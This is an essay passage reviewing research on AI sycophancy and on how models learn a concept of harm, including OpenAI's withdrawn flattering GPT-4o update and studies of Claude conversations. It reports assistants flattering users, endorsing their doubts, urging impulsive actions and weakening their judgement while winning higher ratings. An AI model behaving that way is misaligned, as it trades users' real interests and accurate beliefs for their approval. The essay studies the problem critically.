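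Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. Nobody had specifically asked them to check for flattery, and none of the tests required for a launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

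The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, which the new signal also rewarded. The CAST investigators would have made the same mistake if they had judged the heart drugs by premature beats alone. The testers' impressions were better evidence because the testers drew on a different standard, the Model Spec, which they knew well and which explicitly discourages flattery.

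Experience could also correct the testers. They had noticed a problem with tone, and after the release it became clear that the problem was flattery. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when user trials look good. That rule would have stopped this update, but it would also stop a change that users were right to like and testers disliked. The company would need other evidence to discover that mistake.

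A few days earlier, in its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This assumes that people's later views are a better guide than their first reactions.

### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and elsewhere started from a definition instead of ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly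 convince her that the land is only scrub, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

This definition defers to each user's own values instead of choosing a theory of welfare. Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover those values for themselves. But a conversation rarely reveals someone's deepest values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower her patients even if she never does.

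One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, using descriptions the researchers had written. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of people's ratings. With only four levels this is a lenient test, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

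The table gives the main results. Some of the rates come from Anthropic's own summary of the study. The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate, and "average" means the share of thumbs-up ratings in that whole sample.

| What goes wrong | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Ratings when the potential was moderate or severe | Ratings when there were signs that it had happened |
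|---|---|---|---|---|
| User forms false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| User adopts value judgements that aren't her own | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| User acts against her own values | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

The last row has slightly more signs than severe cases because the researchers also looked for signs in moderate cases. Moderate or severe potential was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 per cent) than in those about software (below 1 per cent).

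Users tended to approve of the conversations that most worried the researchers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term ratings may be a poor guide to people's interests, but also that people may have a lasting wish to let someone else decide. The ratings fit both explanations, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about goals and errors would lead us to expect.

Users' later ratings seem to support the first explanation, because they fell below average once people had acted on the assistant's advice. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then written that they regretted it instantly. But the low ratings are weaker confirmation than they look, since the researchers had often identified these cases by the users' regret. Users who had come to believe a conspiracy theory mostly kept believing it and kept rating the conversations highly. Later ratings are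 therefore much less likely to reveal a delusion than to reveal that someone regrets sending a message.

It is also unclear what could show that the definition was wrong. Sharma and colleagues found no signs in the main sample that anyone had adopted value judgements that weren't their own. They didn't treat this as evidence that it never happens, because people may not notice or may not return to the conversation to complain. That is reasonable, but it means that users' regret could count for the definition while a lack of regret couldn't count against it, which is close to Roxanne's position with her fuel gauge. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users, which would be a fairer test. If people who had asked an assistant to settle their moral questions still thought, years later and after careful reflection, that this had been good for them, the researchers would have a reason to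 doubt that it had harmed them.

Companies usually don't train on raw ratings alone. They often use a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 invented prompts that invited a disempowering reply, Claude wrote up to 32 answers and the preference model chose the best. It chose disempowering answers about as often as they occurred, so it neither encouraged them much nor discouraged them. The model that classified the answers was unreliable. It sometimes put identical pieces of advice in different classes because only one ended with a phrase like "but you know best".

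### Flattery over three weeks

Experiments can compare flattery with a frank or neutral answer, which a study of existing conversations can't do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that was set up either to flatter them or not to. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than the others did, were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, and rated the assistant's answers 9 per cent higher.

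Calling this a harm assumes that most of these people should have made amends, but nobody had independently judged their conflicts, and some may have been right to stand firm. Another part of the research used an explicit standard, the verdicts of an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, eleven AI models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms, so another community might reach different verdicts.

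Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used reports from users over a longer period. In a trial with 1,364 people, some discussed personal problems every other day for three weeks with a flattering assistant, a neutral one or one that challenged them, while others had no assistant. At the end, people with the flattering assistant were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with others as before.

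This result bears on OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Throughout the three weeks, people found the flattering assistant more helpful than the alternatives and felt increasingly understood by it. A company that asked only how satisfied they were with the assistant would have concluded that flattery was good for them. The researchers found the downside because they also asked about the rest of people's lives. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one.

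Ibrahim and colleagues didn't need to decide who was right in anyone's quarrel, but their standard can also be questioned. A participant might say that the assistant had shown her how badly her friends listened, and that her lower satisfaction was now accurate. The trial suggests an answer, because the fall in satisfaction was linked to how close the assistant came to making people feel as understood as their friends did, which it had achieved by agreeing with whatever they said.

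### From ratings to written principles

Companies can also replace users' approval with a written description of good behaviour. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their lives. A classifier found flattery in 9 per cent of them overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Anthropic then invented scenarios about relationships and had Claude write two answers to each. A separate copy of Claude graded the answers by how well they followed Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave.

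Anthropic tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had begun to flatter the user. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't tell how much of this drop came from the new training, because the two models also differed in other ways. Claude models did most of the grading in training and in the measurements, although staff checked a small number of the results. If the models all fail to recognize some kinds of flattery, the improvement might be smaller than it looks.

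Anthropic can revise its constitution, but it still has to decide what counts as an improvement, and it leaves open what good guidance from an AI would be. The method also depends on the grader already understanding words that Anthropic didn't have to define. For example, a grader can follow an instruction to prefer frank answers only if it already has a fair idea of what "frank" means.

### Learning the concept of harm from text

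Language models learn by predicting words in large amounts of text, and people often write about harm in news reports, medical advice, complaints and novels. To predict such text well, a model has to learn which events people call harmful and in what circumstances. One could therefore reply to the circularity objection that nobody needs to define welfare for the model, because it can learn the concept people already use.

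Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, propose a way to use this for robots and other autonomous systems. They start from verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which are used both to describe how an act works and to condemn it. Philosophers call such concepts thick. People, assisted by a language model, can analyze the meaning of each verb to list the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a robot would need to track. For "crush", the list might include the weight pressing down and how much the thing underneath can bear.

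The verbs contain a lot of information about how people get hurt, some of which a designer listing dangers from memory would probably miss. But the acts they describe aren't always wrong, as when a cook crushes garlic or a nurse punctures a vein to take blood. Jebari and Greenberg include the context among the things to extract, so the analysts still have to decide which contexts make an act harmful. For "poison", they would also face the disagreement about vodka.

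The reply answers much of the complaint that builders must supply by hand what the system was meant to learn. They don't have to write down that burns, betrayal and bankruptcy are bad for people, because millions of writers have already done so. But this also means that the learner gets its idea of harm from those writers, so step 5 of the objection still holds. Text is still a much richer source than a blood test or a thumbs-up, because it also contains people's reasons and their arguments that others have misjudged what counts as harm. A model that has read what people with epilepsy say about stigma has material for correcting the clinicians' list, which a learner given only questionnaire scores would lack.

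A model that has the concept won't necessarily act on it, though. In both of the Claude studies, a Claude model identified faults in conversations that Claude had taken part in. A model can evidently recognise flattery in a transcript while it, or a very similar model, continues to flatter users. Companies still have to train models to act on the concept, which requires a signal that rewards the right behaviour.

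### How closely models' judgements match people's

If a model has learned the human concept of harm, its judgements should agree with people's. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They then measured how well models could predict the ratings. The models included WildGuard, which researchers built to screen requests for safety, and GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI.

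| Method of prediction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 39 |
| WildGuard | 36 |
| GPT-4.1, with no examples | 26 |
| GPT-4.1, given average ratings of 100 other requests | 25 |
| GPT-4.1, given one person's ratings of 100 other requests | 20 |

The average ratings hardly helped GPT-4.1, perhaps because it had already learned roughly what people think on average. One person's own ratings cut the error by about a quarter. Much of what the model lacked was therefore information about the particular person, which no amount of general text could provide. People would probably agree more about an ordinary selection of requests, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline ones, such as one asking what academic studies have recorded about self-harm.

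Giving each user a personal standard of harm would resolve disagreement only about harms that fall on the user alone. A request that seems harmless to the person making it may affect someone else who would rate it differently. The text the assistant learns from contains both judgements, so a designer has to choose whose counts.

People's ratings may also be a poor guide to the harms that the studies of flattery found. The raters in *PluriHarms* tended to rate requests involving crime, self-harm or danger to children as more harmful than those involving psychological or social harm. A model that matched these ratings perfectly might give a low harm score to an assistant that left people less satisfied with their friends.

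Models can also differ from people in ways that no individual's view explains. *StereoTales* (2026) compares people's ratings of how harmful 1,580 stereotypes are with ratings from 23 language models. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.64, so the models' ratings accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in people's. The models were slightly more lenient than people overall, but the gap varied considerably with the kind of group being stereotyped. Models from every provider showed the same pattern of gaps, though to different degrees, so comparing one company's model with another's would not have revealed it. *SHARP* (2026), which uses models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to judge how socially harmful other models' answers are, warns that its scores depend on the choice of judges and are not a standard for what is really harmful.

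The match also varies by language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tests whether five moderation systems can tell implicit hate, which can't be recognised from its wording alone, from harmless comparison texts. Only 4 of the 55 combinations of system and language passed, and 3 of those 4 were in French. Depending on the language, one system, a trained classifier, wrongly flagged 39 to 62 per cent of the harmless texts and missed 19 to 54 per cent of the hateful ones. The systems were fairly small, and the largest general models may well do better. But someone who relied on such a system would get different protection in different languages, even where speakers agreed about what was hateful.

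### Harms that few people had written about

A concept learned from text is least reliable where the text gives little guidance, as with Arbital's example of a frozen brain. Something similar happened on a small scale in the study of weakened judgement, when Sharma and colleagues had Claude look for users who treated the assistant as an authority over them, for instance by calling it "Master". Claude also flagged conversations in which users had ordered the assistant to call *them* "Master". The researchers could see from summaries of the conversations that this was the reverse of what they had asked for, but they weren't sure it was harmless, because such users might be developing an inflated idea of their own authority. Neither the researchers' definition nor Claude's understanding of the words settled whether it was harmful.

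People can extend a concept to a new case by asking why they cared about the old ones, and a language model may be able to do the same, since its training text contains many examples of people doing so. Chat assistants are a fairly new case. Until recently almost nobody had regularly confided for weeks in a machine that agreed with them, but there was plenty of writing about human flatterers. That writing, which a model could have drawn on, gave good reason to suspect that flattery from an assistant was bad for people.

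An idea of harm learned from text might still have been wrong about how flattery harms people. Flattery is usually thought to make people vain, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this. After three weeks, people with the flattering assistant didn't rate themselves any more favourably against the average person than people with the neutral one did. The flattered group's satisfaction with their friends and families had changed, however, and it took an experiment to find that out.
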